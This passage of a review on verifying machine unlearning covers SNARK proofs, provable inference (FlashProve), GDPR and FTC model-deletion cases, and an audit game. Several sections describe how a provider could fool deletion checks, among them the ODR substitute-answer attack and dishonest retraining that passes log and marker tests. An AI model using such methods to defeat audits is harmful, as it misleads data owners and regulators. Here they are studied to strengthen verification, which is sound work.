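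The memory limits are less of an obstacle on newer hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes protected machines that include a graphics processor and can run a full model server. The hardware certifies which code is running, and an auditor compares the certificate with published fingerprints of the public source code. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day. AI companies are adopting these machines to keep users' prompts private, but a similar arrangement could certify which retraining program ran. An auditor would still have to read the program to check whether it excluded the right data.

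### Cryptographic proofs of unlearning

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) replaces trust in a chip manufacturer with a mathematical proof. Its system uses a *SNARK*, a compact proof that someone ran a computation correctly, which others can check without seeing the private data it used. The system also uses *hashes*, short fingerprints of files. Two different files can in theory have the same hash, but with a good hash function nobody can find such a pair in practice.

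The company keeps one list of training records and another of deleted records. After every change, it publishes hashes of both lists, of the model and of the information needed to continue training. The procedure works as follows:

1. When the company adds records, it proves that the agreed training program produced the new model and that none of the new records is on the deleted list.
2. When an owner requests deletion, the company moves the record to the deleted list and runs the agreed unlearning program. It then proves that it did both.
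3. The company sends the owner a proof that the record is on the deleted list. The two lists can't overlap, so the record is no longer in the training data.

The proof in step 3 uses a *hash chain*. If the deleted list contains records A, B and C, in that order, its published hash is

h = H(H(H(h₀, A), B), C)

where H is the hash function and h₀ is the starting value. The owner of B receives the value after A and the hashed form of C, recalculates the last two links, and checks that the result equals h. If the company had left B out, the values wouldn't match.

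The chain also covers later updates, because each update needs its own proof and a model that used a record from the deleted list would fail. A single proof of retraining would only cover the day of the deletion, and the company could put the photographs back into the training data the following week.

This check needs no numerical tolerance, unlike the check of an ordinary log, because Eisenhofer and colleagues convert all values to fixed-precision numbers and the calculation gives the same result on any machine. The proof system they use doesn't depend on an honest setup. The owner still has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, and all owners have to see the same published hashes.

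### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues measured the computing resources needed on a server with two processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. They trained small models on 100 artificial records with ten features each, in three passes over the data. They then deleted ten records from the linear regression model in three ways.

| Task | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
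| Deleting ten records by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Deleting them by subtracting their recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Deleting them by reverse training | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a network with two hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Training a network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The proof that a record was on the deleted list took less than a second. Another version of the proof system cut the time to check training to one second, after the user spent about eight minutes preparing, but raised the proving time to about 34 minutes.

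The largest network in the table has only about 50 weights. Its proof covers 300 uses of a training record and took about five seconds per use. Retraining the photograph classifier on 49,800 pictures for thirty passes involves about 1.5 million uses. If the time grew in proportion to the number of uses, the proof would take about 12 weeks even for a network with 50 weights. A useful image classifier may have millions of weights. Faster proof systems have appeared since 2022, but most work on large models has dealt with the outputs of finished models or with light finetuning, rather than full training.

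The methods with the fastest proofs are weaker forms of unlearning. Subtracting a photograph's recorded updates removes its direct contribution but not its effect on later updates. A proof that the company ran this method correctly does not establish how much of the photograph's influence remains.

Certified unlearning could supply the missing guarantee, and a cryptographic proof could show that the company ran the certified algorithm on the right data. Together they would meet both of Thudi and colleagues' requirements. So far, however, the proofs have been practical only for tiny models, and the certificates have been practical mostly for models trained with convex losses.

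The company also gives each upload a unique identifier, so the same photograph uploaded from another account counts as a different record. A dishonest company could create a fake user and add a deleted photograph again. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open. They suggest a public log of all added records, which would reveal repeated data, but a repeat might come from an honest user who uploaded the same picture. The proofs also can't show that the company has destroyed every copy of the original model.

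### A retraining that passes the checks

Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification is fragile. They found that a provider could retrain dishonestly, preserve information from the deleted data, and still pass both Athena's marker test and a check of the retraining log, even with the numerical tolerance set to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of dishonest retraining, but how much it preserved is less clear. The table gives macro F1 scores on a randomly chosen tenth of the training data after that tenth was deleted. SVHN is a set of house numbers photographed from the street.

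| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Honestly retrained | 96.4 | 83.6 | 94.3 |
| Dishonestly retrained, version A | 98.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| Dishonestly retrained, version B | 96.3 | 82.4 | 94.6 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the dishonest models' scores were within about a point of the honest model's. They should have been closer to the original's if the dishonest models had kept most of what it learned from the deleted pictures. The exception is Version A on MNIST, whose score was more than halfway from the honest model's to the original's. It did no better than the honest model on new digits, so it may have kept something specific to the deleted digits.

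Accuracy can miss small traces, so these scores don't show that the dishonest models had forgotten as much as the honest ones. But the marker test also suggests that they had forgotten a good deal. On CIFAR-10, Athena would have cleared the dishonestly retrained model 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for an honest one. The planted trigger no longer worked, so this verdict was correct for the marker itself.

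The theoretical support is also limited. Zhang and colleagues prove that dishonest retraining brings the model near a point where the error on the full dataset, including the deleted data, stops falling. The size of that neighbourhood depends on several constants and doesn't shrink to zero with more training. A model honestly retrained on nine-tenths of similar data might also end up nearby, and the theorem doesn't compare the two.

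The company would also gain little from this kind of dishonest retraining in the ordinary case. It took slightly longer than honest retraining and didn't make the CIFAR-10 classifier noticeably better on new pictures. Zhang and colleagues report a greater benefit when the deleted data is spread unevenly across the categories. There, version B scored 67.3 on new CIFAR-10 pictures and honest retraining scored 65.2, but the standard deviations were four and six points.

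Another kind of cheating, which took less computation, preserved much more. The resulting model still scored 100 on the deleted CIFAR-10 pictures. But it passed the log check only when the auditor allowed some numerical error, and the marker test would almost certainly have caught it. Cheating to save computing time is therefore much harder for a company that faces both an exact check of the procedure and a marker it doesn't know about.

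The more demanding kind is still a problem for anyone who treats a valid log as proof of forgetting. The two conditions establish that each step was correct and used no deleted record, but they don't rule out every way of favouring the old model. Protected hardware and SNARKs can't fix this, because they only make the execution of the same rules more reliable. The agreed procedure has to specify every choice that could affect the result, since the proof won't cover choices left to the company.

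### Proving which model gave an answer

Even a perfect proof of retraining is of little use to the owner if the company answers customers with a different model. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that addresses this problem for language models. A provider first commits to a model and can then prove that a given response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026).

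In the system described in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the provider publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. The system then produces a proof called a SNARK for each request. The user checks the proof against the commitment without learning anything about the weights. A provider that had switched to another model, even a compressed copy of the same one, couldn't produce a valid proof.

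Anthropic and its academic and industry partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
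| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics card |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Extra graphics-card time | About 72 times that of ordinary use, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

A request can't be longer than 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The speed of 110 tokens per second also requires proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. For a single request, the rate falls to about 17 tokens per second, according to Razzaq.

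Few providers would spend 72 times the normal graphics-card time on every answer, but proving a random sample would take less. FlashProve can generate the proof for a request after the model has answered it, so an auditor could wait until then to choose which requests to check. Proving 1% of requests would add about 72% to the graphics-card time. If a company used a different model for 5% of its answers, 100 random checks would miss this only about 0.6% of the time. The auditor would have to draw the sample from real customers' requests, because the company might treat known auditors differently.

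The prototype isn't ready for such use. Its developers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote one of the two verifiers in Lean too. But Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, adds that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

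A working version would still strengthen several earlier checks. An auditor who compared a model's activations before and after deletion could confirm that customers were using the model the company had submitted. Owners who planted markers could check that the company wasn't answering their queries with a special model, as long as everyone relied on the same public commitment. In Tiwary and colleagues' system, where the original model drafts the answers and a filter removes suspicious ones, a proof would show which weights had produced the text. For the photograph classifier, someone would first have to adapt the method to image models.

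But the commitment identifies only the weights, not the training data, so a company could commit to the original model and still give valid proofs for every answer. A new commitment after a deletion request wouldn't be evidence of deletion either, because changing a single weight produces one.

To close the gap, the company would need a proof of unlearning that ends with the same weights as the public commitment. FlashProve can't simply be extended to provide this, because it prepares one commitment for millions of requests that all use the same weights, whereas training changes the weights at every step. At 39 minutes each, new commitments for 15,000 steps would take more than a year. For a short unlearning update of 100 steps, the commitments would take less than three days, but the company would also have to prove the steps themselves, which is harder because the proofs must include the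 gradients. If it proved only the update, the owner would have to trust the company's account of how it trained the original model or rely on other evidence.

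## How papers confuse evaluation with verification

Many papers use "verification" for both an accuracy score on the forget set and a cryptographic proof that a company ran a deletion, even though the two support very different claims.

### Surveys that use one word for both

In their 2023 survey, Xu and colleagues begin the part on verification with the data owner's problem that a provider may claim to have removed data when it hasn't. They then list six kinds of "verification", four of which (retraining, attacks, relearning time and accuracy) are under the heading "Empirical evaluation". Athena, the marker test, directly addressed the owner's problem, but they group it with membership inference under attacks. They write that Athena can check a provider's compliance "with high confidence", yet their summary table rates attack-based checks, relearning time and accuracy as having "inadequate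 verification capability".

Their formal definition doesn't separate the two roles either. An unlearning process is verifiable if some function V gives different results before and after:

V(original model) ≠ V(unlearned model)

If the condition is that the classifier must label fewer of the 200 photographs correctly than before, a company can satisfy it by changing a few weights so that the count falls from 200 to 199. Honest retraining may fail the same condition, because the retrained classifier might still label all 200 correctly if the photographs are easy.

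Weiqi Wang, Zhiyi Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey*, describe a user called Alice who leaves a service and wants her data removed from its model. They call the last step of their unlearning process an "evaluation metric" and, in the next sentence, the verification step. Their table of "Evaluation and Verification Metrics" has ten entries. One is running time, which cannot show Alice that her data is gone, because a company that ignored her request would have the shortest time. Another is the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, which Alice cannot calculate.

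Another entry is the *forgetting rate*,

FR = (AF − BF) / BT

where BT is the number of forgotten examples that a membership test recognises as training data before unlearning, BF is the number it misses before unlearning, and AF is the number it misses afterwards. According to the survey, a method is effective if AF is greater than BF. Suppose the test recognises 150 of the 200 photographs before unlearning and misses 50. If it misses 51 afterwards, the forgetting rate is 0.7% and the method counts as effective, although almost any further training could change the result for one photograph.

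A failed membership attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful unlearning. Weiqi Wang and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient, but they still call it necessary. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) ran a simple membership test on models that had been retrained without ten records from a set of credit data, and so had never trained on them. The test was still 70% accurate, where chance is 50%.

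Xue and colleagues are more careful. They define verification as a yes-or-no judgement, V(w′, D_f), about an unlearned model w′ and a forget set D_f, and they distinguish the owner, the provider and the auditor. But many of the methods they cover need inputs that aren't in the formula, such as the original model, a retrained model or a training log. They also include accuracy and relearning time among these methods. This is partly deliberate, since they want verification to serve "the design and evaluation of unlearning methods" as well as legal accountability.

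Zhang and colleagues were objecting to the 2023 survey when they said that owners have no retrained model and providers may cheat. Zhou, Fu and Dai make a similar distinction in their TruVRF paper. They call distances between unlearned and retrained models "optimization metrics rather than verification metrics", because these help a developer improve a method but don't expose misconduct.

The choice of word matters because it hides three errors. Some writers treat a provider's benchmark score as evidence for users that the model has forgotten. Others present a check as suitable for outsiders when it needs access that only the provider has. Still others criticize an evaluation metric for missing a kind of fraud that its designers never claimed it could detect.

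### A benchmark score as evidence for a user

Suppose the company tells the owner of the 200 photographs that its unlearning method comes within one point of retraining on a standard benchmark. The company measured this on test models before the request arrived, so the score would be the same whether it then unlearned the photographs or ignored the request. The score is therefore no evidence either way about whether the company complied. If the owner has other evidence that the company ran the method, the score can help them estimate how much the photographs still influence the model.

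*RULER* has "verification" in its title and "evaluation" in its section headings. Cosma and Finke discuss individual erasure requests under European law, but their main results concern unlearning methods. Their measure M₂ compares the unlearned and retrained models' activations for each deleted record, then subtracts the typical similarity for retained records. A negative value means that the two models' activations are less similar for the deleted records than for the retained ones. Four unlearning methods passed the usual output tests, yet M₂ differed significantly from zero in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size.

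Each of those significance tests pooled 100 runs on ten datasets. M₂ also needs a retrained model that started from the same random weights as the original, which a data owner could never obtain. The results also depend on whether the test uses the median or the mean for retained records. In another version of the test, Cosma and Finke found that all 12 combinations were significant with the median, but only 3 were with the mean. Researchers can report and discuss both results, but in a dispute over one deletion, each side would pick the version that suited it.

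Another of their measures, M₄, needs only the unlearned model's activations and the data, not a retrained model. For each deleted record, it finds the most similar retained record and ranks that similarity against the same figure for the retained records. An average rank of 0.5 counts as proper erasure. However, if the deleted records are a random sample, a provider that did nothing should also score about 0.5, because the original model trained on both groups in the same way. M₄ is more useful when the deleted records differ as a group from the retained ones, and it detected memorisation of individual people in models trained on face images.

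### Checks for outsiders that need an insider's access

Xu, Zhu and Zhou say in their abstract that users of a machine-learning service can verify unlearning by comparing training pictures recovered before and after unlearning. In the paper's setup, however, users can only upload data and send prediction or deletion requests. Recovering the pictures requires the model's weights, so a trusted third party has to obtain the weights and do the recovery. They state this assumption openly, but someone who read only the abstract would expect a test that users could run themselves.

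Xue and colleagues repeat the mistake in their survey. They describe this method as recovering pictures from the model's parameters, but cite it as an example of black-box reconstruction when they compare access requirements. They also write that relearning time typically needs only black-box access. But measuring it requires training the model further, which nobody can do by sending queries. A company might offer customers a finetuning service, but the owner of the deleted photographs would then have to upload them again.

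Even Zhang and colleagues, who distinguish evaluation from verification most firmly, write that data owners can check a retraining log by reproducing every step, although in practice only an auditor could obtain the log.

Readers can also misunderstand "black-box" when a paper uses it correctly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give their auditor black-box access to the training and unlearning algorithms, so the auditor can run them on data of its choice without reading the code. A reader who knows the term from chatbots might assume it means sending questions to a finished model.

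In TruVRF, the data broker runs the check, so the person whose data are at stake has to rely on the broker. Zhou, Fu and Dai argue that brokers have a reason to be honest because they need people to trust them with data. But the broker also sells data to the companies it checks, so the data owner is trusting one of the provider's suppliers instead of the provider.

### Faulting a metric for missing fraud

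Zhou, Zhu and Liu built an attack called Output-Level Deceptive Response (ODR) to show how easily a provider can fool tests of a model's outputs. It has two versions:

- For requests to remove a whole category, the provider retrains only the classifier's last layer, so that the answers for that category look confused. The earlier layers, which contain most of what the model learned, stay the same.
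- For requests to remove individual pictures, the provider doesn't change the model at all. It keeps a list of the pictures, and when someone submits one of them, it returns the model's answer to a different picture from the same category that was never in the training data.

Across three datasets and both kinds of request, ODR passed an accuracy test 99% of the time, LiRA (a likelihood-ratio form of membership inference) 96%, and TAPE (which compares outputs before and after unlearning) 97%. RUV, the paper's own check of activations, rejected more than 99% of the same submissions.

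This is a serious warning to data owners about relying on outputs that the provider controls. But it doesn't make accuracy or LiRA a bad tool for an engineer comparing unlearning methods, since the engineer would have to install the list of substitute answers and so would know about it. Zhou, Zhu and Liu call accuracy and LiRA "verifiers" and score them on catching fraud. This is partly excusable, because the surveys had already classed both kinds of test as verification.

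The comparison also changes both what the auditor examines and whether the provider can replace it. The output tests use answers that the provider can replace, while RUV uses activations from software that Zhou, Zhu and Liu assume can be trusted. If an auditor ran the submitted model in the same software and looked only at its outputs, the list of substitute answers would have no effect. The version that retrains the last layer would still work, because the submitted model itself produces the misleading answers. That version is therefore better evidence for looking inside the model.

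Xu, Zhu and Zhou fault evaluation metrics in a similar way. They write that verification based on accuracy has "consistently proven ineffective" and cite the 2023 survey. They co-wrote that survey, which classified accuracy as a form of verification.

### Nine checks compared

The table shows what authors call each check and what claims it can support. The trust column lists what someone relying on the result must assume.

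| Check | Authors' term | Access needed | Trust assumed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | Verification, in the survey by Xu and colleagues | Outputs, forget set, retrained model | The tester ran each method as described | A method comes close to retrained accuracy |
| M₂ (Cosma and Finke) | Verification and evaluation | Activations, retrained model, all the data | The same | A method leaves traces in the activations |
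| RULI (Naderloui and colleagues) | Evaluation | Procedure access, many training runs | The same | An algorithm leaks information about vulnerable examples |
| Lower bound on ε (Sarmasarkar and colleagues) | Auditing | Procedure access, many training runs | The runs used the real algorithm | The algorithm's ε is at least a certain value |
| Athena | Verification | Queries, markers planted before training | The provider can't recognise the trigger or the sender | Marked data still affect the model, or no longer do |
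| Influential sample pairs (Xu and colleagues) | Verification | Queries, altered training pictures, the model's architecture | The provider can't identify the reaction picture | The altered pictures have lost their effect on it |
| Picture recovery (Xu, Zhu and Zhou) | Evaluation and verification | Weights of both models | The third party is honest and both models are genuine | A picture was recoverable before unlearning but not after |
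| RUV (Zhou, Zhu and Liu) | Verification | Activations of both models, forget set, retained data | The software is honest and customers use the submitted model | The model changed mainly on the requested data |
| Cryptographic proof of unlearning | Verification | The proof and published hashes | The cryptography is sound and customers use the proved model | The company ran the agreed procedure |

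Seven of the nine use the word "verification", but the access they need ranges from ordinary queries to a retrained model and all the data. Only two of the seven, Athena and the sample pairs, test the model that answers the owner's own queries, and both require preparation before training.

### The case against a sharp line

The same statistic can serve for both evaluation and verification. An engineer could plant Athena's markers in trial data and count trigger responses to find out which unlearning method removes the markers best. A data owner could use the same count to test a provider, but would also have to keep the trigger secret.

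The distinction between evaluation and verification also doesn't depend on the provider's motives. TruVRF's "lazy server" deliberately deletes only some of the requested data. If a bug made an honest company's deletion script skip the same files, the resulting model would be the same. The company would want to know, so verification is useful even when nobody suspects fraud.

An auditor can have more access than the provider, so access doesn't distinguish the roles either. In *TrustErase* (2026), a central "verification authority" trains the model and distributes secrets to the companies that run it. When a user asks for unlearning, the authority checks that the outputs or activations match the expected ones within a set tolerance, and certifies the result. The authority could run almost any evaluation in the table. The user has to trust the authority completely instead of taking the company's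 word.

The strongest argument against sharply separating evaluation from verification is that verification depends on evaluation. Zhou, Zhu and Liu could calculate RUV's error rates only because they had made every submission themselves and knew which ones were honest. Without such experiments, an auditor wouldn't know how often a check accuses honest providers. Approximate unlearning adds to this dependence because it always leaves some of the deleted data's influence in the model, so a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold for how much is acceptable. Choosing that threshold requires measurements on models whose history is known.

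These objections are right that statistics and people can't be sorted into two groups, but evaluation and verification still support different claims. An evaluation supports the claim that an algorithm, run as described, leaves little of the data's influence in the model, while a verification supports the claim that a particular company removed particular records from the model it now uses. Getting from the first claim to the second requires explaining why the provider couldn't have produced the same result without unlearning the data. A data owner needs this explanation, unlike an engineer who ran the algorithm.

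### Questions to ask of a paper

A reader can test any claim to verify unlearning with a few questions:

- **Who runs the check, and can that person obtain every input?** The answer is often in the threat model rather than the abstract. If the check needs a retrained model, only someone able to repeat the training can run it.
- **What would the result be if the provider had done nothing?** M₄ may give the ideal score in this case. It is also worth asking about a provider that deleted other records, or only half of the requested ones.
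- **Which inputs does the provider control once it has seen the request?** These may include the answers to queries, the copy of the original model and the choice of retained data.
- **Does the result concern an algorithm, a submitted model or the model that customers use?** Each step from one to the next needs its own evidence.
- **How often would the check accuse a provider that had retrained honestly?** An accuracy figure that combines honest and dishonest cases can hide this rate.
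- **Did the researchers try to defeat their own check?** RUV's high rejection rate for ODR is weak evidence on this point, because ODR targets tests of outputs. A provider that expected RUV would try to change the activations too.

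## What access regulators and auditors can obtain

The stronger deletion checks require models, data or records that only the provider holds. A regulator can demand some of these by law, while an outside auditor needs the provider's agreement. The data owner is in a weaker position, because the law mainly entitles them to a reply from the provider.

### What European law gives each party

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of the six grounds in Article 17. These include that the person has withdrawn consent, that the data was used unlawfully, and that the company no longer needs it for its original purpose. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair.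 The right covers only information about identifiable people, so a news agency can't use it to have its articles removed from a language model.

The owner of the 200 photographs can withdraw consent and demand that the company erase them, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Under Article 12 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the company must report what it has done within a month, or within three months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the owner about the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. The owner can insist on a reply, but a claim that the photographs have been removed is as hard to check as any other statement by the company.

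Article 5(2) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's basic principles, such as processing data lawfully and not keeping them in identifiable form longer than necessary. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test or kind of evidence. Article 58 allows each *supervisory authority*, a national data protection regulator, to audit a company, order it to provide information, and obtain all the personal data and other information the authority needs for its work. The authority can also enter the company's premises and examine its equipment, subject to procedural law. If the authority finds a violation, it can order erasure, ban the processing or impose a fine.

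The table sets these rights against the needs of the checks in earlier sections.

| What a check needs | Data owner (Articles 12 and 17) | Supervisory authority (Article 58) |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of what the company did | Yes, normally within a month | Yes, on demand |
| Both models, with their weights | No | Probably, if the company kept both |
| The retained data | No | Yes, where they are personal data |
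| Training and deletion records | No | Yes, if they exist |
| New runs of training and unlearning | No | Unclear |

The entries on models and new runs are interpretations, because Article 58 doesn't mention either. An authority could plausibly argue that it needs the weights to investigate a complaint. It would be harder to require the 60 runs per method that Sarmasarkar and colleagues used, since a power to obtain information may not include a power to make the company run new experiments. An auditor hired by the data owner has none of these powers and needs the company's agreement.

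Even a regulator may be unable to run RUV, the test that compares activations, because it needs the original model, which a company that takes erasure seriously may have destroyed. If the company has also deleted the photographs, the owner's copies may be the only remaining forget set. A company could lock the original model away for a future audit, but it would then be keeping what the owner wanted gone. Article 17 makes an exception for legal claims, though it's doubtful that this would cover keeping a whole model in case somebody complains.

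Full access also creates the privacy risk that Tang and colleagues describe, because a sensitive audit can expose people in the retain set. This risk matters less for an authority, which can already demand those people's data, than for a private auditor.

### Whether erasure reaches the weights

If a model's weights contain no personal data, a right to erase personal data doesn't apply to them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, rather than assume that it is, because the weights may have "absorbed" information that someone could later extract.

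The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so the EDPB expects a public model to be more resistant to attack than one that only employees can reach.

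The photograph classifier is a borderline case. It outputs only categories such as "dog" and "truck", so the company could argue that nobody can extract a photograph from it. A successful reconstruction from the weights would defeat that argument, and a reliable membership test would weaken it. The EDPB lists both attacks among those a company might test against, but adds that passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. Sun and colleagues make a similar argument about failed membership inference.

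This legal test of anonymity depends on what someone could learn from the model, whereas exact unlearning depends on what the model would have been without the data. A fine-tuned classifier might pass the legal test because no single photograph is easy to detect, even though an audit of the whole forget set puts ε above 80. A model can also meet the definition of exact unlearning but fail the legal test. If a company retrained a chatbot without someone's web page, the chatbot could still give out that person's address because it appears on another page.

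If a company unlawfully trained a model that contains personal data, the EDPB says authorities can order the company to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided this is proportionate. They may consider how serious the violation was, how much data it involved, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could retrain the model instead. People can also request deletion, although this may be technically complex for AI models, according to Velli's (2024) legal commentary on the EDPB's opinion.

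It is unsettled whether a company can satisfy an ordinary erasure request with an approximate update, and how much influence the data may still have afterwards. The EDPB mentions unlearning only as one possible safeguard for companies that rely on their own "legitimate interest" instead of consent. Such companies could let people report that a model has memorised their data, then assess unlearning techniques in response. These safeguards are generally meant to go beyond what the law already requires, so including unlearning among them is weak evidence that Article 17 requires it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 EDPB publication as a sign that policymakers were looking at how unlearning could fit into enforcing deletion rights.

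The opinion is clearer that the company bears the burden of proof. If an authority has studied the company's documents and still can't confirm that the company took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the authority may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. An inconclusive result therefore counts against the company, as it does in EVE and RUV but not in Athena.

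However, much of the evidence that an authority reviews comes from the company. The EDPB's list of documents includes the company's risk assessments, its measures against known attacks, and reports on who tested the model, how, and with what results. Most of this is evaluation rather than verification. It can show that a company chose a sensible method, but an authority would have to use its investigative powers to find out what happened to the 200 photographs.

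### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided the question of partial influence by requiring a company to delete entire models. The company, Everalbum, ran a photo-storage app called Ever and developed face-recognition technology. In 2021, it settled allegations, which it neither admitted nor denied, that it had deceived users about face recognition and about what happened to their photos when they deactivated their accounts.

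The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users, including their photographs. The company also had to delete *face embeddings*, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent a face, unless the user had expressly agreed to their creation.

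This settlement was stricter than some earlier ones. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in privacy cases, but neither had to give up algorithms developed with the data. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the new settlement an "important course correction", according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest.

The FTC's order required Everalbum to confirm each deletion in a sworn written statement and send a sworn compliance report after a year. It also allowed the FTC to demand further reports and records within ten days, interview staff who agreed to it, and pose as a customer, but it didn't require anyone to test a model.

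Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision by the time its compliance report was due. In the report, Paravision repeats the deletion requirements in full but answers them in one sentence, saying that it sent the required statements on time. Elsewhere it states that the technology it sells was not trained on information collected through the app. During the public consultation on the order, the World Privacy Forum had asked for compliance reports to be made public, according to *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, a summary by the law firm Weil. The FTC has published a redacted version of this report, but readers can't use it to check the deletion.

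If a company deletes a whole model, no one needs to measure how much influence the data still has, but an outsider can't confirm the deletion by querying the model. The company might have kept a copy or used the old weights as the starting point for a new model. Former users who kept their photographs could run membership tests on a current product, but the results would carry the uncertainty about false accusations that Zhang, Das and colleagues describe. A sworn statement is better evidence than an ordinary reply to a customer because lying in it is a crime, but its value depends on the chance that an employee or investigator would expose a lie.

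A 2026 case relied even more on the company's word. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave photographs of its users to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026 without a fine, and Clarifai wasn't accused of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. In April, Clarifai said it had deleted three million photographs and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

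PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. Nine days later, the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted the models. After twelve years, checking whether any newer model had started from the deleted ones would be harder than confirming the deletions.

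### How much auditing is worthwhile

A regulator with the power to inspect still has to decide how often to use it. Lin and colleagues model this decision as a game between an auditor and the provider, which they call the operator. The operator chooses how thoroughly to delete, measured by the ε of certified unlearning, where 0 means complete deletion and infinity means ignoring the request. The auditor chooses m, the number of tests to run, each of which costs c. If the operator fails any test, it pays a fine p and must unlearn again to a required level. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance.

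The probability that the auditor finds a violation is

Detect(m, ε) = 1 − ξ^m · e^(−mε), where ξ = 1 − δ − α

and α is the rate at which a single test wrongly fails a retrained model. The formula comes from the inequality α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ, which means that a test must miss at least a share ξ · e^(−ε) of violations. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor's tests reach this minimum and that their errors are independent. With ξ = 0.99, the value in their simulations, seven tests of an operator with ε = 0.14 would find a violation 65% of the time.

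The operator wants a large ε because thorough deletion makes the model worse. Its loss is G · η² / ε, where η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G depends on the model. If twice as much data has to go, the loss is four times as large. The auditor wants a small ε but also counts fines as income and tests as an expense. If ξ is set to 1, the auditor's best number of tests for a given ε is

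m = (1/ε) · ln(pε/c)

when pε is greater than c, and zero otherwise. This number first rises with ε and then falls. When deletion is almost complete, the auditor is unlikely to find anything and testing isn't worth the cost. When deletion is very poor, a few tests are enough.

Lin and colleagues' main result, the "unlearning audit paradox", is that an auditor may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough deletion more expensive, so the operator deletes less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. Inspecting less is best only when the fine is high and the requests already cover a large enough share of the data. Otherwise, the auditor should test more as requests increase.

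The effect can be small. With a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and the other values from the simulations, the simplified equations give about 7.4 tests when 5% of the data has to be deleted and 7.1 when 25% does. With a fine of 30, the number falls from a peak of 11.0 to 9.8. Raising the fine improves deletion, but each further increase improves it less.

Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor always gets a higher combined score, which includes fines, by announcing the number of tests in advance. But if the auditor cares enough about net income from fines relative to thorough deletion, it will announce fewer tests and the operator will delete less thoroughly. The data owner would then be worse off under the policy the paper recommends.

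A more basic problem with the detection formula is that it omits a second inequality implied by certified unlearning, β + e^ε · α ≥ 1 − δ, which is the stricter of the two when ε is small. If a test wrongly fails 1% of retrained models and ε is 0.14, it can catch at most about 1.2% of violations, while the formula gives 14%.

Repeating the test doesn't avoid the limit, because both inequalities apply to any combination of tests on the same model. Seven independent tests would wrongly fail 6.8% of fully retrained models and could catch at most 7.8% of violations, below the 65% that the formula gives. Setting ξ to 1, as in the main proofs, assumes no false accusations and a δ of zero. Under those conditions, the second inequality implies that no test can detect a violation if ε is finite.

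With a false-accusation rate of 1%, the formula is consistent with both inequalities only when ε is above about 4.6, where the operator has deleted very little. Poor deletion is still easier to detect in general, but the exact equilibrium and the thresholds would need new proofs. The model also assumes that the auditor knows G and η, that each test costs the same, and that someone else sets the fine.

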